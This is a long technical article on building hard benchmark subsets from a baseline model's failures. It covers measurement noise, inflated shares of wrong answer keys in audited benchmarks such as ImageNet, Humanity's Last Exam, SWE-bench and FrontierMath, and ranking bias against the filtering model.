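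The main cause was batching, in which a server processes several requests together. The grouping affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. If two word fragments are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. In one geometry problem, two responses matched for 1,523 characters before one reached the correct answer of 180 degrees and the other reached 120.

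To test this explanation, they ran the same 200 problems with 64 requests at a time and then with one at a time. Results changed on 16 problems with 64 requests at a time and on 4 with one at a time (p = 0.005). The remaining changes may come from the provider's server grouping these requests with those of other customers, which a user can't control.

The model got about 17 percent of attempts wrong on average, so a greedy screen would keep roughly 33 of the 200 problems. Six of those would be nearly a fifth of the hard set, a share not much better than the example pool's under a one-attempt screen.

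A single greedy result can also mislead about whether a model improved or got worse. On one algebra problem, the model appeared to improve, but the share of correct answers among its 128 random attempts had fallen from 13.3 to 2.3 percent.

### Measuring the baseline again

The easiest correction is to run the baseline again after the screen and compare candidates with its new score instead of zero. In the example pool, the new score would be about 22.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points for a single run.

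Xu and colleagues gave a model eight attempts at each of 10,999 MATH problems and kept 1,163 that it solved about half the time. They then ran 128 new attempts per problem to serve as the baseline. The average solve rate rose from 52.2 percent in the selection attempts to 55.2 percent in the new ones. Individual solve rates also spread out, because many problems had true solve rates further from one half than their rates in the selection attempts. These changes did not bias the later comparisons, which did not use the selection attempts.

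The average should exclude the screening attempts, because on the remaining problems they are all failures by construction. If a team screens the example pool with eight attempts and then runs eight more, the baseline scores 4.8 percent on the new attempts. Averaging all sixteen would give 2.4 percent.

Dropping the problems that the baseline solves on the new run, to reset its score to zero, only screens the pool again. After two screens with one attempt each, the example pool would still have about 313 problems, and the baseline would solve 13.5 percent of them on a third run.

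### Running a frozen copy through the pipeline

A fresh baseline score corrects the average, but a team may also want to say which problems a candidate has newly learned to solve. It then needs to know how many problems would appear newly solved if nothing had changed. It can find out by putting an unchanged copy of the baseline through every evaluation step a candidate goes through, as Xu and colleagues did.

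The frozen copy of the baseline needs the same prompt, time limit, number of attempts and marking software as the real candidates. Prompt wording matters especially. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing it moved results about 11, 16 and 58 times as much as rerunning the same system. If the frozen copy ran with last month's prompt, its score would reflect the difference in prompts as well as luck.

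The copy should also be measured as many times as the candidates. On the 1,163-problem set, a frozen model measured twice appeared to lose 5 problems. Xu and colleagues had measured each trained model four times, and when they simulated four measurements of the frozen model, the median apparent loss rose to 8.

One frozen comparison is rarely enough. Xu and colleagues re-estimated the two-success rule's false rate from every possible subset of their eleven evaluations. With subsets of four, the estimates ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 percent, and they stayed within two percentage points of the full result only once the subsets had nine. Few teams will have nine runs at the start, but a team that reruns the incumbent whenever it tests a candidate will collect them over time.

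It is also possible to calculate the false rate from estimated solve rates. If q is the solve rate of a problem and X is the number of correct answers in a second run of k attempts, the expected rate for a requirement of m correct answers is

E[(1 − q)^k × P(X ≥ m)] / E[(1 − q)^k],

where E is an average over all the problems. For one and two required successes, this gave 15.8 and 4.4 percent, compared with measured rates of 17.6 and 5.8. Xu and colleagues warn that the calculation is too optimistic, because it treats a problem with no recorded successes as impossible. The warning is sound in principle, but both calculated figures fall inside their own 95 percent intervals. The calculation seems a reasonable substitute where solve rates are well known, as they were here from 1,408 attempts per problem.

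A frozen copy can't reveal problems that arise only when a model changes. After one round of training on a stronger model's long solutions, 65 percent of the new model's responses hit the length limit, up from 16.5 percent. By the end of the third round, it appeared to have lost 177 problems on the 1,163-problem set. But among responses that finished, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 84.5 percent. The frozen model's responses never grew longer, so the only way to detect the length problem was to count the responses that were cut off.

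### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

Xu and colleagues eventually abandoned thresholds. They pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts at each AIME problem. They used Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates when the counts are small, to check whether the trained model's successes in 128 attempts were too many to be luck.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it once in 128. If both models have the same chance of solving it, the success was equally likely to be any of the 1,536 attempts, so the chance that it came from the trained model is 128/1,536, or 8.3 percent. The chance that two successes would both come from the trained model is about 0.7 percent, so two would be fairly strong evidence of a change. With only one baseline run of 128 attempts, it would take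 seven successes to provide similarly strong evidence.

Testing 60 problems creates 60 chances to mistake luck for progress, so the analysis also controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The usual procedure ranks the problems from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last rank j at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × j/60, and accepts every problem up to that rank as a finding.

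The method was checked by treating each baseline evaluation in turn as a trained model. It produced no false improvements in any of the eleven evaluations, whereas an uncorrected 5 percent cut-off produced 13 in 660 tests. With only eleven evaluations, the chance of at least one false finding in a new one could still be as high as 24 percent.

### Distillation and self-training under the corrected test

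Xu and colleagues used this test to compare two ways of improving Qwen3-8B. In distillation, the model trained on correct solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. In self-training, it learned from its own answers. They tried three versions of self-training: keeping answers that matched the answer key, keeping answers that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts, and reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the majority. All the methods used the same training problems.

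The closest analysis covered 22 AIME problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved 10, 11 and 8 of these in three training runs, while no self-training run improved more than 2. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent cut-off by the number of tests, distillation still improved 6 or 7 and self-training at most 2.

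The reinforcement learning version deserves little weight in this comparison because its model collapsed into endless repetition. But the other two versions, which did not collapse, also improved on very few of the rare problems.

Distillation raised overall accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and it had an extra effect on the rarely solved problems in a statistical model that allowed for each method's overall gain. It raised the odds of solving them about 6.8 times as much as self-training on key-matched answers did, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3.5 to 13.

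The result is much less clear for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved in 1,408 attempts. Across all the training runs, distillation improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Xu and colleagues state that no self-trained model got more than one correct answer in 128 on any of the ten, but their results table lists improvements that would have required at least two correct answers.

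A larger test might settle the matter. If training raised a never-solved problem to a solve rate of 1 percent, the method would detect the change only 37 percent of the time, and there were only ten such problems. A zero-success screen would have kept only those ten, so the evidence is weakest for the problems a hard set is supposed to contain. The experiments also covered a single model family and three short rounds of training.

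## Wrong answer keys among the surviving problems

A baseline's answer can fail to match the key because the baseline made a mistake or because the key is wrong, and a failure screen keeps the problem in either case. Giving the baseline more attempts removes problems it failed through bad luck, but few of those with wrong keys, because a correct answer never matches a wrong key. As the screen gets stricter, problems with wrong keys therefore tend to make up more of what survives.

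A faulty problem can make a strong model fail every time even if its answer key contains no wrong answer. A coding task's tests may reject solutions that work, or a question may leave out something the solver needs to know.

### The error-share formula

Take a pool of N problems. If a share π of them have wrong keys, there are πN such problems, and if a share c of those survive the screen, πcN remain. The hard set as a whole contains fN problems, where f is the share of the pool that survives. Dividing πcN by fN gives the share of survivors with wrong keys:

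θ = πc / f.

Here θ is a share of problems, rather than a model's ability as in the Rasch model above. The screen multiplies the error share by c/f, which is greater than 1 whenever problems with wrong keys survive more often than the others.

In the example pool, π is 0.03, and c is 1 because the baseline never matches a wrong key. A perfect solver would never match one either, so the highest possible score is 1 − θ.

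| Failed attempts in the screen | Share of pool that survives (f) | Survivors with wrong keys (θ) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100% | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| 8 | 18.7% | 16% | 84% |
| 32 | 10.7% | 28% | 72% |
| 128 | 10.0% | 30% | 70% |

Giving this baseline more attempts can't raise the share of faulty problems above 30 percent, because the other 70 surviving problems are valid ones that it never solves. A stronger baseline that solved 40 of those 70 would raise the share to 50 percent, leaving 30 valid problems and 30 faulty ones in the hard set.

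In practice c is often below 1. On a five-option question, a baseline that guesses at random has an 83 percent chance of choosing the wrongly keyed option at least once in eight attempts. If it does, the screen discards the question. A wrong numerical answer is much harder to match by accident, so c is probably closer to 1 for mathematics.

### A measurement on ImageNet

Measuring c for a real screen requires checking the answer keys of the discarded problems as well as the survivors. Guo (2026) could do this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, because people had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong.

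Guo ran 103 public image classifiers on these photographs and tried hundreds of ways of screening them. One standard classifier gets a quarter of the images wrong, and 28 percent of those have wrong labels. Keeping only the images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet all get wrong leaves 1,892. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 percent have wrong labels. The figure is 69 percent under the older relabelling, which agrees with the newer one on only 86 percent of images.

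Only 11 percent of these surviving images are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model identifies, which is what a benchmark builder would be looking for. Most of the other correctly labelled images show several objects, so a classifier may have named a different object that is also in the picture.

The published figures imply that about 21 percent of the wrongly labelled images survive the 66-classifier screen (c ≈ 0.21), compared with 1.6 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Most wrongly labelled images are removed because at least one classifier predicts the same wrong label. The screen still multiplies the share of wrong labels by more than five, because so few correctly labelled images survive.

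Guo also fitted a curve that predicts θ from π and f. It assumes that c is proportional to a power of f, so θ grows by a constant factor each time the number of survivors halves. The factor is 1.34 when the builder adds more models and 1.49 when the builder gives one model more attempts, each on a different crop of the image. For two families of classifiers left out of the fit, the curve's average error was 2.4 percentage points, but the images were the same ones used in the fit, which makes this a weaker test than one on new images. Other tests gave mixed results.

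| Screen | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule (four models fail) | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule (one model fails on 324 crops) | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| All 66 classifiers fail, on new images (ImageNet-V2) | 46% | 67% |
| ImageNet-A's rule (one model fails on ten crops, 200 classes allowed) | 60.4% | 24.1% |

The first, second and fourth rows apply the rules of published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation images, so they don't measure the quality of the benchmarks themselves.

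ImageNet-A's rule is the exception, where the curve predicts far too many wrong labels. The rule lets the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. With fewer wrong options, the classifier fails less often, and only 2.3 percent of the images survive. On the curve, a survival rate that low corresponds to a very strict screen. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, 6.9 percent of the images survived, 28 percent of those had wrong labels, and the curve's prediction was within 4 points.

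The curve erred in the opposite direction on ImageNet-V2 and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Only 0.8 percent of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, but seven of the 13 images that survived one of the strictest screens had wrong labels. The best classifier misses only 0.8 percent of the test set, so few correctly labelled images survive alongside the mislabelled ones. A team whose baseline already solves nearly everything should expect the same. Guo advises checking a sample of the surviving problems by hand before relying on the curve for a new pool. Guo also plans to release the code and data.

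### The effect on rankings

Wrong labels change models' scores more than their ranking. ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark built from classifier failures, and about half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo re-marked the models on that half, accepting only classes that the relabelling had found in each picture. The ranking barely changed. Kendall's τ was 0.93, so about 3 or 4 in every 100 pairs of models swapped order, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

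This roughly matches the arithmetic. If no candidate matches a wrong key, every candidate loses the same points. In the example pool after 32 failed attempts, a 10-point lead on the valid problems becomes a lead of about 7 points on the whole hard set. The lead is still the same number of problems, and the faulty problems add no noise because every candidate fails them.

The ranking is less reliable when some candidates' answers match the wrong keys. On the re-marked images, the best model gained credit for 26 percent of its original errors but lost credit for 13 percent of its original successes, because in those cases it had named objects that weren't in the picture. Its accuracy rose by only 1 point. A two-place change in rank also matters more to a team choosing between its two best candidates than to someone reading a leaderboard of 103 models.

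### Humanity's Last Exam

No audit of a language or coding benchmark includes a comparison as good as Guo's. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues accepted questions for it only after leading models had failed them.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and a group of outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, while the remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. The auditors objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made and that it is probably a solid.

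The exam's organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how many experts have to object.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in the exam. They had experts judge each question and its answer, and they compared the answer with eight attempts by each of several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and a final group of experts chose between the repairs or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

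Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected a wrong key, since some changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 percent on the text-only questions where the problem or the answer changed, and from 33 to 43 percent on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26 percent of the text-only set (10 points divided by 38). The same calculation for the six other models in the results table gives between 24 and 29 percent, which is close to what FutureHouse found in two subjects.

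The corrections may slightly inflate the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues used model answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so a corrected key may sometimes agree with the models because they influenced it. But the corrections didn't change the order of the seven models on the full set. They did narrow some gaps. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 5.6 points to 3.5.

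None of this shows how many of the errors the screen caused. Every question in the exam had passed it, so there is no unscreened group to compare with. Hurried reviewing could also explain some of the errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. An audit of some of the roughly 57,000 submissions that the screen rejected would provide a comparison, if the organisers kept them.

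### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the audited tasks, or 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task requires a program to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One of these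 tasks came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one of them. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it can't show how much the selection raised the error share. If none of those tasks are faulty, π is 16.4 percent and the selection multiplied the error share by 3.6. If they are faulty as often as the audited ones, the selection did not change the error share. For tests that are too strict, the truth is probably nearer the first case, because a model that repeatedly passes a task has shown that the task's tests accept at least one solution.

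A model can pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. On a hard set full of such tasks, a candidate model that has memorised the original code can outscore one that is better at programming.

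OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken, while software engineers, working separately with five on each task, judged 249 to be broken. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag got no deeper review, so this audit has no comparison group either. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

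The best model had already passed 80.3 percent of the tasks and failed at most 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken. Some of those tasks probably have tests that are too lenient, since the engineers named tests that let incomplete solutions through as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Keeping only the tasks this model failed would discard the broken tasks it passed, so the faults in the hard set would mostly be ones that make scores too low.

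*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the right design for estimating π. Lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, a bug in the software made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of", and the tests required the same behavior, so only a wrong solution could pass. A reader who replied to the post had audited the whole benchmark and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. That figure is informal, but if it is right and the best model failed even half of those tasks, they would account for 38 to 61 percent of its failures.

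### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems in four tiers, from undergraduate exercises to research questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the fourth. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent.

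Epoch reviewed all the tiers and found errors in about 43 percent of the 300 problems in the first three, compared with 38 percent of the 50 in the harder fourth tier. This suggests that writing harder problems doesn't by itself produce more wrong keys. Testing a failure screen would instead require counting the errors among the problems that a particular model failed.

According to a summary in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised all the scores and left the rankings broadly similar, as on ImageNet-Hard and Humanity's Last Exam.

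Regrading stored answers is not enough when the question itself is wrong. The January 2026 change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier repair of two faulty problems. In one, the error was in the grading program, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that five models had been right. In the other, the question was wrong, so Epoch had to run the models again on the corrected version.

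### Finding the wrong keys

**Checking keys before screening** covers every problem, but reviewers miss some errors, and screening then makes the missed errors a larger share of what's left. Three experts reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 faulty ones still got through. If reviewers of the example pool catch 24 of the 30 wrong keys, the remaining six are 0.6 percent of the pool but 7 percent of the hard set after 32 failed attempts.

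Reviewing only the surviving problems with the same care would leave the same six and take about a tenth of the work. Reviewers can also see what the models answered, which helps them notice other possible answers. The engineers who checked SWE-bench Pro formed their own opinion of each task before looking at the models' attempts, so that the attempts wouldn't sway them.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of review works. ImageNet-A followed its screen with a manual selection of clear, single-object pictures. An annotator working for Guo reached a decision on 140 of 200 sampled images and found wrong labels on 10 percent of them, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. However, the annotator couldn't decide on the other 60, so the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7 percent of those left still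 had errors. In the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, Guo found that 32 percent of images had no correct label among the accepted answers.

The main weakness of human review is that hard questions are hard to check. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 questions even after several rounds of expert review. Dropping such questions makes the answer keys more reliable but may remove the hardest valid problems.

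In Guo's results, at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got each of 5,735 images wrong. According to both relabellings, 444 of these images showed the labelled object and nothing else from ImageNet's classes. Other classifiers scored 22 percent on the full 5,735 and 44 percent on the 444, so the set was still hard after this strict clean-up. It was also less than a tenth of the size, partly because the clean-up removed crowded pictures with correct labels.

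Stronger models can help filter out wrong answer keys in two ways. MATH-Beyond keeps a problem only if a stronger model reproduces its key. A wrong key then survives only when such a model makes the same mistake, but the filter also removes the hardest valid problems. The alternative is to ask models to judge whether each key is wrong and remove only the problems whose keys they reject, which keeps more of the hard problems but also more of the wrong keys.

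The share of wrong labels that model judges catch depends on the material. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge ImageNet labels and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On images chosen by failure screens, they caught 68 percent of the wrong labels, and 86 percent of their rejections were right. On ImageNet-A, they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found. A team that uses model judges should have people check a sample from the same hard set, including problems the judges approved.

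**Item response analysis** looks for problems that strong models fail more often than weak ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 multiple-choice and preference questions. They describe the chance that a model of ability A matches the key as

P = g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

where D is the question's difficulty, s is how sharply the chance changes with ability, and g and u are the curve's lower and upper limits. This extends the Rasch model, in which g is 0, u is 1 and s is the same for every question.

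For a sound question, even a hard one, u should be close to 1, because a strong enough model will nearly always get it right. So Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with u fixed at 1 and once with u fixed at 0, and compare the fits. If u = 0 fits better, models tend to match the answer key less often as they become more capable, and they list the question for review.

Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong keys according to GPT-5.4, which was used because checking thousands of questions by hand wasn't practical. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key, reached 91.5 percent. Both methods need a varied panel of models. In the top 100, the full method was right 98 percent of the time with all 114 models, 85 percent with 15 and 71 percent with seven.

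On a hard set, the method can mistake a question with a convincing wrong option for one with a wrong answer key. Six of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, looked suspicious because weak models guessed at random while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel treat these six as false alarms but did not have experts check them.

The more serious drawback is that the analysis can't assess a problem that every model fails, because strong and weak models get the same result. Land and Bikel removed 27 such questions before fitting and read them by hand. The strictest screens keep only problems like these. A builder using the method should therefore apply it to the whole pool, with a panel that includes models much stronger than the baseline, and have human reviewers check any problem that no model solves.

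Faulty problems are worth keeping in a separate list, because a candidate that matches their wrong keys may have memorised the benchmark. One model in Land and Bikel's panel agreed with 78 percent of the suspected wrong keys on preference questions, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. They note that this doesn't prove the model trained on the answers, since it could have learned the same bad habits as the people or programs that wrote the keys. In either case, its score on the original benchmark would have been too high.

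## Which models and skills the hard set misrepresents

A hard set can mislead even when its answer keys are perfect, because it contains only problems the baseline failed. This puts the baseline, and any model that makes similar mistakes, at a disadvantage. Pruning also removes most of the problems that test what the baseline already does well, so a candidate model can lose those skills with little effect on its score.

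### Equal on the pool, unequal on the hard set

Suppose a pool contains 500 algebra problems and 500 geometry problems. Model A solves each algebra problem with probability 0.9 and each geometry problem with probability 0.5. Model B has these probabilities swapped, so both score about 70 percent on the pool. If a team gives A one attempt at each problem and keeps the problems it fails, about 50 algebra problems and 250 geometry problems remain. Screening with B instead would leave about 250 algebra problems and 50 geometry problems.

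The table gives expected scores on fresh attempts for A, B and two other models.

| Model | Solve rate, algebra | Solve rate, geometry | Full pool | Hard set from A's failures | Hard set from B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 70% | 57% | 83% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 70% | 83% | 57% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 73% | 47% |

A and B are equally good on the pool, but B leads by 27 points on the hard set built from A's failures. Measuring the baseline again does not remove this gap, because these scores already come from new attempts. D is 10 points worse than A on the pool but beats A by 17 points on the same hard set.

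The size of the distortion depends on how closely two models' strengths match. Let a be the baseline's solve rate on each problem and b another model's. After a one-attempt screen, the other model's expected score is

mean(b) − Cov(a, b) / (1 − mean(a)).

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when both models tend to do well on the same problems. For the baseline itself, it equals the variance of the baseline's solve rates. In this example, that variance is 0.04 and the baseline, A, fails 30 percent of the pool, so A loses 0.04/0.3, or about 13 points. B's covariance with A is −0.04, so B gains about 13. The same problems tend to be hard for most real models, so nearly all lose points, but the baseline and models closely related to it will usually lose the most.

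Bowman and Dahl warn that keeping only the problems an adversary model fails rewards developers for making models that are "different without being better". The test leaves out the problems the adversary solved, so a new model's mistakes on them never count. They point out that a developer could exploit this by training a model only on data the adversary had not seen, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less.

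### Filtering with 18 different models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the bias by using each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary, the model used to choose which examples stay. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, removes examples whose labels simple classifiers can predict from the adversary's features. In the paper's version, the classifiers learned only from training examples and then filtered a separate test set. The first round usually removed more than half of the test set.

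The experiment covered four English datasets: SNLI, MNLI (another set of sentence pairs with the same three labels), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The adversary, a partly trained copy of each model, supplied the features for the filter. The copies evaluated on the filtered tests had the same starting model but were trained separately on the full training data.

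Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. Most of the 18 models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI test. On the problems left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. Scores fell less on the two multiple-choice datasets, and most models stayed well above chance.

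The order of the models also changed from one adversary to another. On MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45 percent when the adversary was strong. Neighbouring models were about 0.6 points apart on average, so a few examples can reorder them. Phang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the unstable rankings, and it seems likely. On the multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, though not in a consistent order.

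Each model dropped several places in the ranking when it was the adversary and the test was filtered with its own features, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. None rose. Noise does not explain this pattern, because a filter that only shuffled the ranking would have moved weak models up about as often as it moved strong ones down.

There was also slight evidence that the bias extends to models that resemble the adversary. On three of the datasets, the weakest models scored slightly better as the adversary became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may rely on the same crude rules, so a filter built on one of them keeps examples where those rules fail, and the other weak models get these wrong too. A stronger adversary gets those examples right, so the filter removes them.

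The filtered tests also contained a larger share of examples on which people disagreed. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and at least three had to agree for the dataset to include it. Agreement was high among the examples removed in the first round and fell among the remaining examples as the adversary became stronger. Some of the remaining examples may be mislabelled, but people can also reasonably disagree with a majority label that is itself reasonable. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, though some regulators have argued that it does.

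When annotators split three to two on an example, a model that gives the minority's answer gets no credit. A hard set made largely of such examples mostly measures how well models predict the majority's answer. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these examples and scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of human answers.

### Examples people wrote to fool one model

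Adversarial NLI, the dataset behind Dynabench's first rounds, provides a smaller test of the same bias. BERT-Large was the target in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. Phang and colleagues trained their models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on all three rounds.

About half the models scored at chance on the first round. On the later rounds, most scored at chance, except for the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. A model that guesses among three labels gets about a third right, so doing much worse takes consistent mistakes, which the writers had looked for. The pattern was broadly similar on AdversarialQA, a reading test whose writers targeted three different models. Its questions were harder for every model, and slightly more so for the target. But only two of the targets were among the 18 models, so this is much weaker evidence than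 the filtering experiment.

### Later results with language models

Most of the 18 models were small by today's standards (45 million to 1.5 billion parameters), and developers had to train each one for a specific task. Two later papers found much steadier rankings after filtering.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied AFLite to TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models avoid common falsehoods. The model rankings stayed close to the originals, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) removed 68.9 percent of ARC, a set of school science questions, by dropping those that did little to tell models apart. It reports practically no change in the ranking.

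Neither result contradicts Phang and colleagues on the bias against the adversary. *Judging by the Cover* took its features from a text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers and was not one of the models being ranked. SMART filtering aims to remove uninformative questions, whereas a failure screen keeps whatever one model got wrong. A high correlation over a wide range of models can also hide changes in order between models with similar scores, which are usually the ones a team has to choose between. Still, the two papers suggest that a filter can discard many questions without changing a ranking much, provided it does not single out one of the ranked models.

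### Losing skills the baseline already has

In the algebra and geometry example, algebra makes up half of the pool but only a sixth of A's hard set. If the hard set required two failures in a row, only 5 of the 130 remaining problems would be algebra, less than 4 percent. A candidate that solved 90 percent of the geometry problems and none of the algebra problems would score 45 percent on the pool but 75 percent on the one-attempt hard set, well ahead of A.

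For this reason, Bowman and Dahl argue that adversarial filtering makes a benchmark less valid. They think a benchmark should test the full range of skills its task requires, so that a clear improvement on it carries over to any other reasonable test of the same task. Adversarial filtering can systematically remove examples that test essential skills the adversary has mastered. They also note that any imperfect model would fail a test made up entirely of its own errors.

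A team can defend a hard set as a stress test, rather than an estimate of ordinary performance, when it uses the set to find and fix weaknesses. This defence is much weaker when the team promotes whichever candidate scores highest, because the new system will also have to do the ordinary work.

Bowman and Dahl suggest evaluating systems frequently on a conventional benchmark and occasionally holding adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool every system and the organisers compare how difficult each was to fool. Since every system is a target, no single model starts at a disadvantage.

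### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around its models' weak spots, with difficult conversations drawn from real use. The score is the share of responses that do not break the company's content policies, measured without the extra safeguards that protect the public product. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI's most recent flagship system card, for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for several generations.

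| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
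| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

The average across categories, weighted equally, rises from 91.6 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.4 for GPT-5.4, then falls to 93.0 for Sol. These small changes are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gave GPT-5.5 a self-harm score of 95.9 percent, 4 points higher than in July. The three older models' scores match exactly in both cards, which suggests that OpenAI reran only GPT-5.5. The apparent fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 may therefore be partly due to a change in the model's version or in the grading.

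The scores in the hate row also can't be compared directly across models, because OpenAI says it merged harassment into this category in July, but the three older models still have their April scores for hate alone. GPT-5.5's rise from 86.8 percent in April to 100 percent in July is hard to interpret too, because OpenAI had traced the low April score to translation requests that did not break its policies.

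When the prompts and marking stay the same, a higher score shows that the new model handles these difficult conversations better. If the set was built from failures by the older model or a close relative, some of the gain may come from the older model's disadvantage on it. OpenAI describes the source of the failures only as its "existing models", so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is.

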